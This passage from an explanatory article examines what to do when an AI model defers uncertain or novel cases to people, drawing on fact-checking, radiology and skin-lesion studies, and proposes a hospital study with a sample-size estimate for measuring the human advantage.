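Xu and colleagues tried a more helpful format on the questions where their model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with an explanation for each. People's accuracy rose by about 10 points, to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People were mostly adopting the model's correct answers, so a company that paid them to answer these questions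 would get about the same accuracy as it would from the model alone.

Better tools or training might change this. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and fact-checking experiments, says developers could train models to concentrate on information people aren't already using. Moehring also suggests training people to reason about probabilities. Either could help with deferred cases, but people would need to practise on cases where the model's confidence is misleading, since it is likely to be misleading on novel inputs.

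### Other ways to handle a flagged case

A program can combine the person's answer with the model's, instead of leaving that to the person. In the radiology experiment, a statistical combination had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. In the fact-checking experiment, the best combination scored 75.3%, hardly more than the 74.9% from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Combining answers works best when error consistency is low, but a person has to answer every case. It also requires similar past cases to set the weight given to each answer, and a novel input has few or none.

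Asking several people costs more but can raise accuracy. In the study by Xu and colleagues, individuals answered 43.5% of questions correctly, and taking the most common answer from a group of about three raised this to 49.9%. If each consultation costs as much as 0.02 of a mistake, consulting two more people costs as much as 0.04 of a mistake and prevents 0.064 mistakes per question. But voting can also lower accuracy, so it is a bad choice for a novel case that misleads most people. When three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, the majority is right 65% of the time if each person is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

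Retaking a poor photograph may improve accuracy more than passing it to a doctor. The program in the study by Han and colleagues did 10.3 points better on good photographs than on poor ones, so a successful retake could gain up to 10.3 points, while passing the poor photograph to a general physician would gain 5.5. If the lesions in both groups are equally hard to diagnose, asking for a new photograph is better when slightly more than half of the retakes are good. More information about the patient can also help. In the radiology experiment, clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' diagnosis, whereas the AI's predictions did not clearly improve them.

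Consulting a second model is easy, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if it learned from similar data. Switching to a better model is more promising. Replacing GPT-4o with Sol and web search raised the AI's fact-checking accuracy by 13 points, about eight times the gain from the best division of work between people and GPT-4o. Sol scored about 80% without web search, so nearly half of the improvement came from the search.

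The system can also withhold a decision. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right about a case and a doctor has a 60% chance. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and asking the doctor adds 0.02, the expected loss is 0.45 with the model and 0.42 with the doctor, so deferring is better than using the model's answer. But if waiting a month has a loss of only 0.3, waiting is better than both. Waiting helps only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a test or a visit to a specialist, and the 0.3 has to include the cost of that test or visit.

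### A study that would measure the advantage directly

No study described so far measures A for the people who would receive a system's deferred cases. A hospital could measure it by building on the earlier idea of saving the model's unused answers. The flagged cases should go to the doctors who normally get them, during ordinary shifts and with the usual information, and nobody should see the model's answers until the doctors have decided. If the hospital already defers these cases, the study wouldn't change anyone's care.

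The average human advantage over all flagged cases equals qA − (1 − q)B, so the hospital can compare it directly with c. It should still record which cases were truly novel, and how. The hospital needs a better detector if doctors do well on the novel cases but badly on the false alarms, and it should stop deferring novel cases if doctors do badly on those too.

Patients whom both the doctor and the model cleared would also need follow-up. The Seoul study of skin lesions, *Assessment of deep neural networks*, is a useful precedent for measuring doctors in real practice, but it lacked this follow-up.

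The hospital could also test what to show the doctors. In one part of the radiology experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, with different information each time and at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The hospital could do the same with stored cases, showing doctors a photograph alone or with the patient's history, each with and without the model's answer. It would then need to test any rule it chose on new cases, as in the fact-checking experiment, because the rule that does best on one set of cases does so partly by chance.

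Such a study would have to be large. Let d be the share of cases on which exactly one of the doctor and the model is right. To have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the human advantage on novel cases exceeds the cost of asking, the hospital needs about

n = 7.84 × (d − A²) / (A − c)²

novel cases. If d is 0.30 and c is 0.02, that is about 350 cases for a true advantage of 10 points and about 2,600 for one of 5 points. A hospital that flags 1,000 novel cases a year would need more than two and a half years to confirm the smaller advantage, and several hospitals might have to pool their cases.

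By then, the hospital would probably have replaced the model, so it should keep the original images and records and run each new model on them before using it. The doctors' answers would remain a fair comparison as long as the doctors and their working conditions hadn't changed much and no developer had trained a model on the stored cases.
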